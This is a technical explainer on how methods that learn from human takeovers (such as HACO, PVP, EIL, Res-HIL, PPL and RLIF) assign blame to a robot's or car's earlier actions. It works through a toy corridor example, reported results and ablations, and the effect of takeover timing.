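| Keyboard | 0.857 | 14,600 | 0.139 | 19,200 |

Peng and colleagues explain that people tend to push a gamepad stick to its limits. HACO's unbounded comparison keeps raising the values of these extreme actions, so the agent learns to swing between them. PVP's values stop rising near +1. This explanation fits the results, including HACO's better score with the wheel, which produces fewer extreme inputs.

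But even with a wheel, the rerun reached only 36%, so the device can't account for the whole gap to 83%. The rest must come from the supervisor, the settings or the code. PVP's 86% is about the same as HACO's original 83%, and PVP had 10,000 more steps. The rerun is reasonable evidence that HACO is fragile and that PVP works better across different controls, but the gap between 86% and 14% doesn't measure the difference between the two ways of assigning blame.

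### Other tasks and ablations

In CARLA, PVP completed 73% of test drives after 24,000 steps, 6,600 of them driven by the supervisor. Unlike HACO's CARLA test, this one used the same town for training and testing. Peng and colleagues changed parts of the method here:

| Version | Steps driven by supervisor | Share of route completed | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full PVP | 6,600 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
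| Designed reward added | 4,400 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| No balanced sampling | 2,800 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| No data from the agent's own driving | 4,200 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| CQL comparison in place of the ±1 labels | 8,000 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Random variation in the policy | 12,300 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Each changed version was again run only once. The success rates are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 test drives per version, so the difference between 0.33 and 0.27 may be a single drive. The drop from full PVP is large in every case, but the supervisors also drove for different amounts of time, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of changing the method.

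The stochastic version did worst even though its supervisor drove almost twice as much. Participants said it swerved often and was hard to catch when it suddenly headed for the side of the road. Making HACO deterministic, however, lowered its success rate from 40% to 20%.

In the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, PVP took 16 minutes to learn to drive a set of routes. The supervisor drove 1,200 of the 20,000 steps. TD3 with a designed reward needed 300,000 steps for a similar result. PVP also solved a MiniGrid task with two rooms and a door, which plain DQN failed to learn.

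Five college students with driving licences and gaming experience tried the methods in random order and rated them from 1 to 5. A high stress score means the participant felt relaxed.

| Method | Follows my intentions | Performance | Stress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PVP | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Intervention weighted regression | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| HACO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

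With five participants, small differences such as 4.7 against 4.5 mean little. HACO's low stress score is more informative because it matches the complaints about jerky driving. A tired supervisor may take over at worse moments, so a smoother agent could improve the labels.

### PVP4Real on mobile robots

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, extended the method to real robots and called it PVP4Real. It keeps the ±1 labels, the TD loss and the two buffers, and adds an imitation term to the policy's training. The policy now minimises

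$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(s,a)\,\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\,I(s)\log \pi(a_h \mid s)\,\right]$$

The first term favours actions with high values. The second, which applies only during takeovers, makes the supervisor's action more likely, as HG-DAgger does. The policy can therefore learn a correction before the value network learns that correction's value. The target network moves 5% of the way towards the original at each update, ten times as fast as in PVP, so it closes half the gap between them in about 14 updates. At this system's five steps per second, with one update per step, that takes less than three seconds.

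A wheeled delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor from camera and depth images while avoiding obstacles and people. It and a four-legged robot also learned to follow a person from about four metres away. Each training session had 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including overheads, although the project page by Peng and colleagues gives 20 minutes for the corridor task. The researchers compared the results with plain imitation trained on about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations, with 20 trials per test.

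| Test | PVP4Real | Plain imitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor: moving straight | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Corridor: fixed obstacles | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Corridor: moving people | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Corridor: emergency stop | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Following, wheeled robot: sudden stop | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Following, four-legged robot: sharp turn | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The sharp turn never occurred in training. The imitating robot lost sight of the person and couldn't recover, because its demonstrations contained almost no such situations. In PVP4Real's training, the robot's own mistakes put it in these situations, and the supervisor showed it what to do. HG-DAgger also collects takeovers, so it would share this advantage. The robot tests include neither HG-DAgger nor a version without the TD loss, so they don't show how much the value learning contributed.

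A simulated comparison in MetaDrive did include other takeover methods, with eight runs each. PVP4Real completed more of the task than HACO and the window-labelling method of Spencer and colleagues, and it needed fewer takeovers than PVP. The supervisor was a trained driving policy that took over whenever it assigned a low enough probability to the agent's proposed action. It therefore reacted to proposed actions before the car carried them out, which no human driver in these experiments could do.

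## Labelling a fixed window of steps instead

PVP can learn to favour the fast entry to the corridor, because credit for the supervisor's correction spreads back to it. Labelling a fixed window of steps avoids this for every step that the window covers. The designer chooses the window in advance, for example the last 15 steps before each takeover, and the learner treats every step in it as bad without working out which one caused the trouble. The method works after a single takeover and needs no value function. But the right length depends on the supervisor, the task and the fault, and even the two versions of the corridor need different lengths.

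### Early window methods

The method that Spencer and colleagues tested on a small car is Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, describe it in more detail. The agent's last 15 steps before a takeover count as bad, its earlier steps count as good enough, and the supervisor's steps are examples to copy. EIL learns a cost score $Q(s,a)$, where lower is better, and compares it with a threshold $B$. A good enough step should score at most $B$ and a bad one more than $B$, so the penalties for breaking these rules are

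$$\max(0,\,Q(s,a)-B) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(0,\,B-Q(s,a)).$$

A similar penalty makes the supervisor's action score lower than the alternatives in the same state. The penalties have no margin, so a score of exactly $B$ for every action would satisfy all of them. So what the agent learns depends partly on where training starts.

This score isn't an action value, despite the letter $Q$, because it involves no reward or discount factor and nothing links the score of one step to the score of the next. A bad label affects an earlier step only if the two steps have similar features, such as their distance from an obstacle.

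The window is 15 steps long because of how the car plans. At each step, the car picks one of 64 short manoeuvres, each 15 steps or about 3 metres long, carries out the beginning and picks again. A manoeuvre that ends in a wall therefore enters the plan about 15 steps before the car reaches the wall. Spencer and colleagues judged that this planning distance mattered more than the supervisor's reaction time, which was usually much shorter. They report that a poorly chosen window length gradually reduces performance to about the level of HG-DAgger, but they give no results for other lengths. On the right turn where it drove more smoothly than HG-DAgger, EIL needed 1,120 steps of driving to stop colliding, while HG-DAgger needed 560.

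The journal article also tests an inconsistent supervisor in a racing game. The simulated supervisor often gave very different scores to similar-looking states, so EIL labelled some good steps as bad and some bad ones as good. EIL learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. HG-DAgger, which doesn't use a window, followed the same pattern, so the problem isn't specific to window labels.

Sirius, another early method, uses the window in imitation learning. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sirius marks a fixed number of the agent's steps before each takeover as suboptimal and gives them zero weight when the policy learns to copy the data. If the window is too short, the policy may still copy a mistake made before the window starts.

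TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, was designed for a trainer who presses buttons to approve or disapprove of the agent's behaviour, not for takeovers. It divides each press among several recent steps, in proportion to the probability that the trainer was reacting to each one. Suppose the supervisor in the braking log pressed a disapproval button at 30 metres. Suppose also, using invented figures, that people react within half a second 10% of the time, in half a second to a second 60% of the time, and in 1 to 1.5 seconds 30% of the time. Step 3 then gets 10% of the disapproval, step 2 gets 60% and step 1 gets 30%.

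This accounts for the time a person needs to notice and respond, but not for the time the car takes to get from a mistake into visible danger. In the corridor, a supervisor with instant reactions would still take over at $s_3$, two steps after the choice of speed had made the takeover unavoidable. TAMER doesn't pass blame back over that gap, because it picks the action with the best predicted immediate feedback and doesn't add up future feedback.

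### Windows of two and three steps in the corridor

Suppose the car enters the corridor fast and holds its speed at $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the supervisor takes over at $s_3$. This table compares the action at fault with the labels from windows of two and three steps.

| Action | At fault if there is no way out | At fault if braking at $s_1$ works | Window of 2 | Window of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
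| Fast at $s_0$ | yes | only if the car tends not to brake | not marked | bad |
| Hold at $s_1$ | no | yes | bad | bad |
| Hold at $s_2$ | no | no | bad | bad |

If there is no way out, the window of two steps does not include the mistake. More data won't fix this, because every takeover at $s_3$ produces the same labels, which never mark fast as bad. In EIL, fast would even count as good enough.

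The window of three steps includes fast, so the learner correctly prefers slow. It also labels the actions at $s_1$ and $s_2$ as bad, although they made no difference. In a lookup table, this does little harm once the car has tried both actions in each state, because braking and holding speed get the same bad label. Until then, whichever action the car hasn't tried wrongly looks better. A neural network can also spread the bad labels to similar states, such as an open road where holding speed is fine.

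If braking at $s_1$ works, the shorter window does better. Like a best-action backup, it marks the failure to brake as bad but not fast. The window of three marks fast as bad on every drive where the car then fails to brake, even though the car could still have escaped by braking.

If a car fails to brake 80% of the time, the fixed window labels "fast" as bad 80% of the time. This is arguably right, since such a car should enter slowly. But, like RLIF's penalties in the kerb example, these labels go out of date as the car improves. A policy-average backup would use the current policy instead.

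### A window penalty inside TD learning: Res-HIL

Res-HIL, the method of Iavorskaia and colleagues, combines a window with bootstrapping. A robot arm starts with a policy that imitates 20 demonstrations. This policy stays fixed while a second network learns a correction to add to each of its actions. The robot gets a reward of 10 for success and −2 for failure, and the takeovers change the rewards of the steps before them:

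$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - \lambda\rho^{\,i}, \qquad i = 0,\dots,I-1$$

Step $t$ is the agent's last step before the takeover. The window length $I$ is 3, the largest penalty $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the decay $\rho$ is 0.6, so the penalty is 0.05 at step $t$, 0.03 at step $t-1$ and 0.018 at step $t-2$. Iavorskaia and colleagues let the penalty decay because they are less certain that earlier steps contributed to the takeover. The robot takes seven steps per second, so the window covers about 0.43 seconds.

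TD learning carries these penalties back beyond the window. With Res-HIL's discount factor of 0.97, about a third of a penalty reaches states five seconds earlier, unless the robot could still have avoided it in between. The window therefore doesn't limit how far back the blame goes, but it does affect the learned values.

The next table shows the corridor under several penalties. The discount factor is still 0.9, and the step closest to the takeover gets a penalty of 1. Slow is worth 0 throughout. In the last two columns, braking at $s_1$ works, but the car fails to brake 80% of the time.

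| Steps penalised | Fast, no way out | Fast, best-action backup | Fast, policy-average backup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last step only, as in RLIF | −0.81 | 0 | −0.648 |
| Last 2, equally | −1.71 | 0 | −1.368 |
| Last 3, equally | −2.71 | −0.8 | −2.168 |
| Last 3, with a decay of 0.6 | −1.71 | −0.288 | −1.368 |

With bootstrapping, the window of two no longer misses the action *fast* when there is no way out, because the penalties at $s_1$ and $s_2$ add up to −1.9 and 90% of that passes back to $s_0$. The harmless actions at $s_1$ and $s_2$ also get no blame once the car has tried the alternatives, because both actions in each state have equally low values. So TD learning corrects both faults the windows had in the original corridor.

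A best-action backup can't correct a penalty on fast when braking works. With the window of three, it gives $s_1$ a value of 0 because the car could brake there, but fast itself still has an average reward of −0.8. That reward depends on what the car did after entering fast, whereas TD learning assumes that a step's reward depends only on its state and action. Res-HIL's decay reduces the error to −0.288. The penalty fades only as the dataset fills with drives in which the car entered fast and braked.

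The overlap also counts a single takeover several times. Fast has a value of −2.71 with three equal penalties, more than three times its value under RLIF. Making all the penalties larger doesn't change which policy is best if they are the only rewards, but if there is also a task reward, a large total could teach the agent to avoid takeovers at the expense of the task.

Iavorskaia and colleagues limit the total penalty by penalising only the steps before the first two takeovers in each attempt. Before discounting, the penalty is at most 0.098 for one takeover and 0.196 for two. These are very small compared with the success reward of 10, since finishing just one step later near the end of the task lowers the discounted reward by 0.3. With penalties this small, the cap matters only if takeovers are very frequent. The cap also means that if the robot needs two takeovers while routing a cable,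 a later mistake in plugging the cable in gets no penalty.

The tests of Res-HIL used a real arm and five versions of three jobs: inserting a peg, fitting a lid, and routing a cable before plugging it in. Success rates ranged from 50% to 100% across tasks after ten minutes of training, and from 88% to 100% at the end. HIL-SERL, which also learns from takeovers but trains the whole policy, eventually did about equally well on the pegs but never completed the cable task. This comparison can't show how much the window contributed, because Res-HIL also builds on a fixed imitation policy and copies the supervisor's corrections.

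The ablation on the easier peg task is more useful:

| Version | Success | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full Res-HIL | 100% | 8 minutes |
| Correction network not started at zero | 100% | 16 minutes |
| No takeover penalty | 92% | still not settled after 30 minutes |
| No copying of corrections | 20% | still not settled after 30 minutes |

Removing the penalty slowed training a great deal, even though the penalty is small. This may be because the task gives no other reward until the end of an attempt, so the penalty is the only early sign that something is going wrong. Copying the corrections mattered more than the penalty. Iavorskaia and colleagues didn't vary the length of the window, its decay or the cap, so a single penalty on the last step might have worked just as well.

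### Extending the correction forward: Predictive Preference Learning

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* introduces a method called PPL, which puts the window after the takeover instead of before it. PPL uses a model to predict the states the car would have reached by repeating its proposed action. At 30 metres in the braking log, the agent proposes holding speed, so the model predicts states at 20 metres and then 10 metres, still at 20 metres per second. PPL labels the supervisor's action, braking hard, as better than holding speed in all three states. The model supplies the next states missing from the log, so the car never has to carry out the dangerous action.

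At each step of a takeover, PPL applies the supervisor's current action $a_h$ and the agent's proposal $a_n$ to the current state and the next $L$ predicted states. It then trains the policy $\pi$ to minimise the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(a_h\mid\tilde s) - \beta\log\pi(a_n\mid\tilde s)\big)$$

over these states $\tilde s$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls as the policy makes the supervisor's action more likely relative to the agent's. A second loss makes the policy copy the supervisor's actions in the states where the supervisor actually drove. PPL doesn't learn a value function.

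If $L$ is too small, the labels cover few of the dangerous states the agent might enter on its own, but if it is too large, the supervisor's action may no longer be correct by the end of the window. When the supervisor steers left around a cone, steering left is probably still correct a tenth of a second later, but after a full second the car may need to straighten up.

The paper turns this trade-off into a bound on how far the agent falls short of the supervisor:

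$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi_n) \le \frac{U}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon+4(\beta M+\log 2)\,\delta_{\text{pref}}}{2\beta}+\frac{\beta M^2}{8}}+2\,\delta_{\text{dist}}\right)$$

The left side is the difference between the supervisor's expected total reward and the agent's. $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those the agent visits when it drives alone. According to the paper, it should shrink as $L$ grows. The label error, $\delta_{\text{pref}}$, grows with $L$ and measures how far the recorded pairs of actions differ from the ones the supervisor and the agent would choose in the predicted states. The remaining training error is $\epsilon$. $U$ limits how much two actions in the same state can differ in value, and $M$ limits how much their log-probabilities can differ.

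The bound is too loose to help choose $L$. With $M = 1$, no training error and a label error of 0.05, the square root is about 0.90. This term replaces a distance between the two policies that is at most 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing about how well the agent copies the supervisor. A realistic policy would usually have a larger $M$, which makes the bound even looser.

In the MetaDrive experiments, success rose as $L$ went from 2 to 4 and fell at larger values. At ten steps per second, the best window of four steps covers 0.4 seconds. With $L$ between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000. The researchers also used 4 for a simulated table-wiping task, but 6 for fitting a metal ring over a peg, so the setting doesn't carry over to every task.

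They also tested parts of the method in MetaDrive, with a trained driving policy as the supervisor:

| Version | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Full PPL | 0.81 |
| States predicted by a simple vehicle model | 0.78 |
| No labels in predicted states | 0.42 |
| Random action in place of the agent's proposal | 0.38 |
| Copying the supervisor's action in predicted states | 0.36 |
| Preference labels only, without copying | 0.04 |

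Copying the supervisor's action into the predicted states did slightly worse than ignoring those states. Labelling the supervisor's action as better than the agent's proposal nearly doubled the success rate. This makes sense, because an action can be wrong in detail and still be better than the one that was leading to a crash. Most of these runs used the simulator's predictions, but the simple vehicle model worked almost as well, even though it assumes that other traffic stands still.

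With human supervisors and 10,000 steps of training, PPL succeeded in 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for PVP, 11% for HACO and 1% for EIL. EIL's low score may come from moving the method to a different kind of controller, rather than from labelling the steps before a takeover. Its original window matched a car that chose among 15-step manoeuvres, whereas an action in MetaDrive is a single setting of the steering and pedals. EIL also did much better on table wiping, where it succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 58% for PVP.

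A forward window doesn't assign blame to earlier mistakes. If the supervisor takes over at $s_3$ in the corridor, PPL labels $s_3$ and the predicted states after it, but not the choice to go fast at $s_0$. PPL helps with earlier mistakes mainly by showing the supervisor where the agent's current action would take the car over the next second, so the supervisor can step in before the danger arises. If the supervisor takes over at $s_0$ because of this prediction, the correction applies directly to the choice of speed. The display can't help with mistakes whose effects take more than a second to appear.

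### Leaving the steps before a takeover unlabelled

*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* needs no window length because it assigns the final outcome only to the agent's steps after the last takeover. Earlier steps count neither as failures nor as part of a success.

The method, called HABC, uses these labels to estimate $p$, the probability that the robot will succeed from a given state. A separate estimate predicts how many steps remain, and TD learning trains it on successful data. The policy then copies steps from successful attempts with the weight

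$$g = 1 + \tanh\big((1-p)A_v + pA_e\big)$$

before a final rescaling. Here $A_v$ is the change in the log-odds of success over the step, and $A_e$ is negative when the robot makes less progress than expected. If a step lowers the chance of success from 50% to 20% and progress is otherwise normal, its weight is 0.4. If a step raises the chance from 20% to 50%, its weight is about 1.8. HABC can therefore reduce the influence of a poor action even when the attempt succeeds.

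In the corridor, every fast entry leads to a takeover, so only slow entries count as part of a success, and the policy copies them. This works no matter how long before the takeover the mistake happened, but it wastes good data. If the takeover comes at step 450 of a 500-step attempt, the first 449 steps get no outcome label, although most of them may have been fine.

The method also needs attempts that fail without a rescue to learn what a low chance of success looks like. In the experiments, the operator took over and finished the task in about half of the attempts that were going to fail, and let the rest fail. Letting attempts fail is acceptable when a robot is packing a bag, but not when a car is approaching a queue. When the operator finishes the task, there are no agent steps after the takeover, so most of the outcome labels probably came from attempts without a takeover.

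The researchers tested HABC on three two-armed packing tasks. The imitation policy, trained on 200 demonstrations per task, succeeded 36%, 44% and 12% of the time. After a first phase of training with 300 more attempts, HABC reached 60%, 78% and 22%. The best versions after further rounds reached 92%, 88% and 38%. The outcome rule was introduced together with two new estimates, new weights and more data, and the researchers didn't test it on its own. The rule also depends on detecting takeovers reliably, because if one is missed, the steps that made the takeover necessary would get the outcome label.

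### Data, bias and variance

Learning from a window is faster. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single label of −1 from a three-step window moves the value of fast from 0 to −0.1, while one-step TD learning reached only −0.00081 after three sweeps of the corridor. A window also works in methods that have no value function, so the learner doesn't have to wait for accurate value estimates, and errors don't build up along a chain of them. These benefits matter when a person can supervise for only a few minutes.

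More driving reduces part of the noise in these labels. Suppose an agent drives at ten steps per second, the supervisor takes over once a minute, and each takeover marks 15 steps as bad, so 2.5% of all steps are marked. An ordinary action that occurs evenly throughout the drive gets a bad label about 2.5% of the time, while an action that always leads to a takeover within 15 steps gets one every time. With enough data, the learner can tell them apart.

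Collecting more driving data doesn't fix the labels of a harmless action that regularly comes just before takeovers. Holding speed at $s_2$, for example, gets as many bad labels as the real mistake. More data also doesn't help when the mistake happens before the window starts. Both errors are biases that depend on the window's length. TD learning has its own biases, but in the corridor without a way out, exact values assign the blame to fast whether the takeover comes two steps later or twenty.

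In the braking log, the gentlest stop would have started 60 metres from the queue, 1.5 seconds before the takeover. A window as long as Res-HIL's would start only 0.43 seconds before the takeover, when the car was about 39 metres from the queue. EIL's window is about 3 metres long, which a car at this speed covers in 0.15 seconds. Both would miss the best moment to start braking. A 1.5-second window would include it, but if the agent suddenly steered towards a kerb and the supervisor took over at once, the same window would also mark more than a second of good driving.

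Progress often stalls gradually before a takeover, as in *Q-OIL*, so the length of the window could instead adapt to each attempt. Spencer and colleagues suggest inferring the length from the supervisor's behaviour. Iavorskaia and colleagues describe PACT, which uses a model of task progress to find the poor stretch of an attempt. Such a model has to learn from demonstrations, and its mistakes cause errors in the labels.

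A short window combined with TD learning is a reasonable compromise. The window can cover the supervisor's reaction time, and bootstrapping can pass the blame to earlier actions. A window longer than the reaction time starts to penalise decisions the agent could still have recovered from, and even a best-action backup can't remove those penalties.

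## Which takeover timing each method can tolerate

A window must be long enough to cover the supervisor's delay. RLIF, HACO and PVP have no window to set, but they also depend on when the supervisor takes over. RLIF can learn from late takeovers, though it needs more of them, and it works poorly with early ones. HACO and PVP are roughly the opposite, working better with early takeovers than with late ones.

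The examples below use the corridor in which braking at $s_1$ gets the car out safely, so holding speed at $s_1$ is the error. The discount factor is still 0.9, and the supervisor's action at the takeover again has a value of 0.5 in PVP.

### Prompt takeovers

Suppose the car holds its speed at $s_1$ and the supervisor takes over as soon as it reaches $s_2$. RLIF assigns the −1 to holding speed at $s_1$, while braking there has value 0. This label is correct, so TD learning doesn't need to shift the blame to an earlier action.

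HACO and PVP label the agent's proposal at $s_2$ instead. If that proposal has a cost of 1 in HACO, holding speed at $s_1$ has an expected cost of 0.9 until the agent learns to propose something better at $s_2$. In PVP, holding speed at $s_1$ is worth 0.45 once the agent has learned the supervisor's action at $s_2$, while braking at $s_1$ is worth 0 because it never leads to a label. Even one step of reaction time therefore gives the error of holding speed a higher value than braking in PVP, unless the supervisor has also demonstrated braking at $s_1$.

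If the supervisor blocks an error before the car carries it out, HACO and PVP correctly label the blocked action, while RLIF penalises the action before it. A simulated supervisor can block errors this way by reading the agent's proposed actions. A person usually has to guess what the agent is about to do, so blocking the error means taking over early.

### Late takeovers

In the late case, the car holds its speed at $s_1$ and then brakes at $s_2$. Assume that braking at $s_2$ would also have saved the car, with less room to spare. The supervisor sees the error at $s_1$ but needs a step to react, and takes over at $s_3$ regardless of what the car does at $s_2$. RLIF therefore gives the −1 to braking at $s_2$, the correct action.

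With best-action backups, the values settle like this:

| The car has tried | Brake at $s_2$ | Hold at $s_2$ | Hold at $s_1$ | Brake at $s_1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only braking at $s_2$ | −1 | 0 (untried) | 0 | 0 |
| Both actions at $s_2$ | −1 | −1 | −0.9 | 0 |

After the first takeover, the error at $s_1$ gets no blame, because the backup uses the untried action's value of 0. The labels also wrongly favor holding speed over braking at $s_2$, so the next time the car gets there, it holds its speed and the supervisor takes over again. Both actions at $s_2$ are then worth −1, so neither gets blame, and the error at $s_1$ receives −0.9.

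Bootstrapping therefore tolerates a late takeover when every known continuation of the error ends in a takeover. Pronovost and colleagues prove a general version of this for supervisors whose decisions depend only on the current state and action. If some policy can avoid takeovers altogether, the policies that do so are exactly those that take only actions from a certain allowed set. The set excludes any action that leads to states where a takeover is unavoidable, even if the action itself never prompts one. The result describes the policies RLIF should end up with, but not how many takeovers it needs to find them.

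Blaming the error can take many takeovers. Suppose the car has five options at each step and the supervisor is three steps late. In a lookup table with best-action backups, the error gets no blame until at least 5 takeovers have happened. If every sequence of choices leads to a different state, it takes 125 takeovers. A neural network spreads values between similar actions and may need far fewer, but some of the extra takeovers will still happen because the car tries worse actions at a dangerous moment.

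A policy-average backup passes some blame to the earlier action after the first takeover. If the car brakes at $s_2$ 80% of the time, the value of holding speed at $s_1$ is then −0.72. But the −1 on braking makes the car brake less, and if it brakes only 20% of the time, the value of holding speed at $s_1$ rises to −0.18. That action receives the full blame only after the car has also tried holding speed at $s_2$.

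A supervisor who waits to see whether the car recovers causes less trouble than one who is slow to react. Suppose braking at $s_2$ avoids the takeover half the time, while holding speed never does. Braking at $s_2$ is then worth −0.5, holding speed there −1, and holding speed at $s_1$ −0.45. These values rank the actions correctly, because whether a takeover happens now depends partly on what the car did at $s_2$.

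#### When the car can reach the same state without an error

With a slow supervisor, whether a takeover follows $s_2$ depends on what happened earlier, and an action value that depends only on the current state can't represent this. Suppose half the visits to $s_2$ come from a side street, with no error and no takeover. Both actions at $s_2$ then average −0.5, so holding speed at $s_1$ and coming out of the side street are both worth −0.45, even though coming out of the side street was harmless. Adding the last few states and actions to the network's input would let it separate the two routes, but it would then need more data.

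Zhu and colleagues use information from the supervisor instead. In their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), the supervisor grades each takeover afterwards, from 1 for a response to a minor mistake up to 4 for a crash that has happened or can no longer be prevented. LfDI learns a cost for each state and action by comparing stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in a takeover should have a higher total cost than one without a takeover, provided that the supervisor was no more tolerant during the second stretch. The learned probability that stretch $i$ is the worse of the two is

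$$P(i \text{ worse than } j) = \frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i}+e^{C_j}}$$

where $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the total costs. In the side-street example, both stretches contain braking at $s_2$, so that action can't explain why only one of them ended in a takeover. The comparison raises the cost of holding speed at $s_1$ relative to coming out of the side street. The method depends on people judging their own delays reasonably well, and it adds work for the supervisor.

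#### Shifting the penalty further back

A simpler correction is to move each penalty back by the supervisor's reaction time. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues do this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) with COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm that learns from a trainer's praise and criticism. They give a typical feedback delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. On a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, they shifted the feedback back by six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) shifts it by a single step of just over a second and treats the right delay as specific to the trainer and the task.

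COACH also applies feedback to earlier steps through an eligibility trace, a running record of past decisions in which each decision's weight shrinks gradually with age. For ordinary feedback on the robot, the weight halved about every 0.45 seconds.

If RLIF shifted its penalty back by one more step, a single late takeover would give −1 to holding speed at $s_1$ and no penalty to the good braking at $s_2$. But after a prompt takeover, the same shift would wrongly move the penalty from $s_1$ to the fast entry at $s_0$. TD learning can carry a penalty back when the shift is too short, but it can't move one forward, so setting the shift near the short end of the supervisor's reaction times is safer.

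Small changes in where a penalty goes can affect how well a robot performs. *ROVE* (2026) trains humanoid robots from human takeovers and normally puts the penalty after an opening stage in which the operator is still adapting to the robot. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success at erasing a whiteboard from 65% to 50%. *ROVE* attributes the drop to the operator's first adjustments getting mixed up with the recovery. This problem differs from the one in the corridor, and the comparison covers only one task.

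#### HACO, PVP and windows when the supervisor is late

If the car is already braking by $s_3$, neither HACO nor PVP penalises the recovery, but neither learns anything about the error at $s_1$.

If the car still proposes to hold its speed at $s_3$, both methods correct that proposal. If the cost at $s_3$ is 1, HACO gives holding speed at $s_1$ an expected cost of 0.81 until the proposal improves. PVP ends up giving the error a value of about 0.41, slightly less than with a prompt takeover but still above the 0 for braking. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that PVP, unlike COACH, doesn't explicitly account for human delay.

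*Q-OIL* keeps credit from reaching the error that came before the takeover. It adds a bonus reward to each step the supervisor drives and trains two value networks. One learns from the task reward alone. The other, which is used to train the policy, learns from the task reward plus the bonus. Both take the next state's value from the task-only network, so the bonus raises the value of the supervisor's own steps but not of any earlier ones, however late the takeover was. The method still needs a task reward to assign blame for earlier mistakes.

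After a single late takeover, a two-step window labels both the error at $s_1$ and the good braking at $s_2$ as bad. With a longer delay, the error falls outside the window. A very long window can include the error, but Zhu and colleagues concluded that a 30-step window held too many acceptable actions to penalise them all equally.

The right window length also changes during training. Zhu and colleagues expect supervisors to become less attentive as the policy improves, because they come to trust it to recover from small mistakes. A window chosen in the first session may be too short by the last. RLIF needs no new setting when supervisors take longer to intervene, but it may need many more takeovers.

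### Early takeovers

Now suppose the supervisor remembers that the car failed to brake at $s_1$ on earlier drives, and takes over as soon as the car arrives there, before it can hold its speed. RLIF gives the −1 to the earlier action, entering fast. Bootstrapping passes blame only to earlier actions, so no number of these takeovers will teach the car to brake at $s_1$.

Early takeovers can still teach useful caution. For a car that fails to brake 80% of the time, entering fast had a value of −0.648 even when the supervisor waited for the error. An early takeover lowers that value to −1, which exaggerates the blame but correctly ranks entering fast below entering slowly.

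Once the car has learned to brake, entering fast is about as good as entering slowly, but the same label keeps its value at −1 as long as the supervisor keeps taking over at $s_1$. The takeovers also prevent the car from showing that it would have braked. If the supervisor does not take over on half the drives and the car brakes properly on all of those drives, the value of entering fast rises only to −0.5.

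RLIF also needs a more cautious action that would have prevented the takeover. If the supervisor takes over at $s_1$ whatever the car's speed, both ways of entering are worth −1, so neither gets any blame. The car can only learn to avoid the street altogether. The car therefore learns something useful from an early takeover when the supervisor would have let a more careful approach continue and the car's present driving makes that care necessary.

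HACO and PVP label what the agent proposes at $s_1$. If the agent proposes to hold its speed, they penalise the error that the supervisor expected. If the agent proposes to brake and the supervisor brakes too, neither method penalises the proposal, so a wrong guess by the supervisor does little harm. RLIF penalises entering fast in both cases, because it doesn't use the agent's proposal.

This advantage is weaker when the supervisor acts many steps ahead. In the earlier example of a cyclist near a crossing, the supervisor brakes at 60 metres, where the agent's proposal to hold speed is still fine. HACO gives that proposal a cost of 2 if the agent is applying light throttle, and PVP labels it −1. But both methods also compare the agent's and the supervisor's actions at every later step of the takeover. If the supervisor keeps control until 30 metres and the agent still proposes to hold speed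 there, that proposal gets a low value too. However, the car would be going more slowly by then than if the agent had driven, so the label may not apply to the state in which the agent would have made its mistake.

When a person takes over early, a window before the takeover marks only actions that came before the expected error. The forward window in Predictive Preference Learning suits this case better, but its best driving setting covers only 8 metres at 20 metres per second. If the window starts 60 metres from the crossing, it labels states only down to 52 metres, well before the point where late braking would become dangerous.

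### Penalties that go out of date

An early takeover reflects what the supervisor expects the agent to do, based on how it drove before. Old takeovers stay in the replay buffer even after the policy improves.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that human feedback in general depends on the learner's current policy. In their experiment, online participants trained a virtual dog to cross a grid to a goal quickly without stepping on green cells. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The dog behaved that way for two rounds, and in the third it always took the same safe but indirect route. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. These were the average ratings for the first step of the third round:

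| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Bad: walked straight over the green cells | 9.8 |
| Alright: took the safe detour | −18.3 |
| Good: took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it when it wasn't. The ratings varied a lot within each group, and participants gave them by moving a slider rather than by intervening to protect a car. But the change from praise to criticism is hard to explain if feedback depends only on the state and the action.

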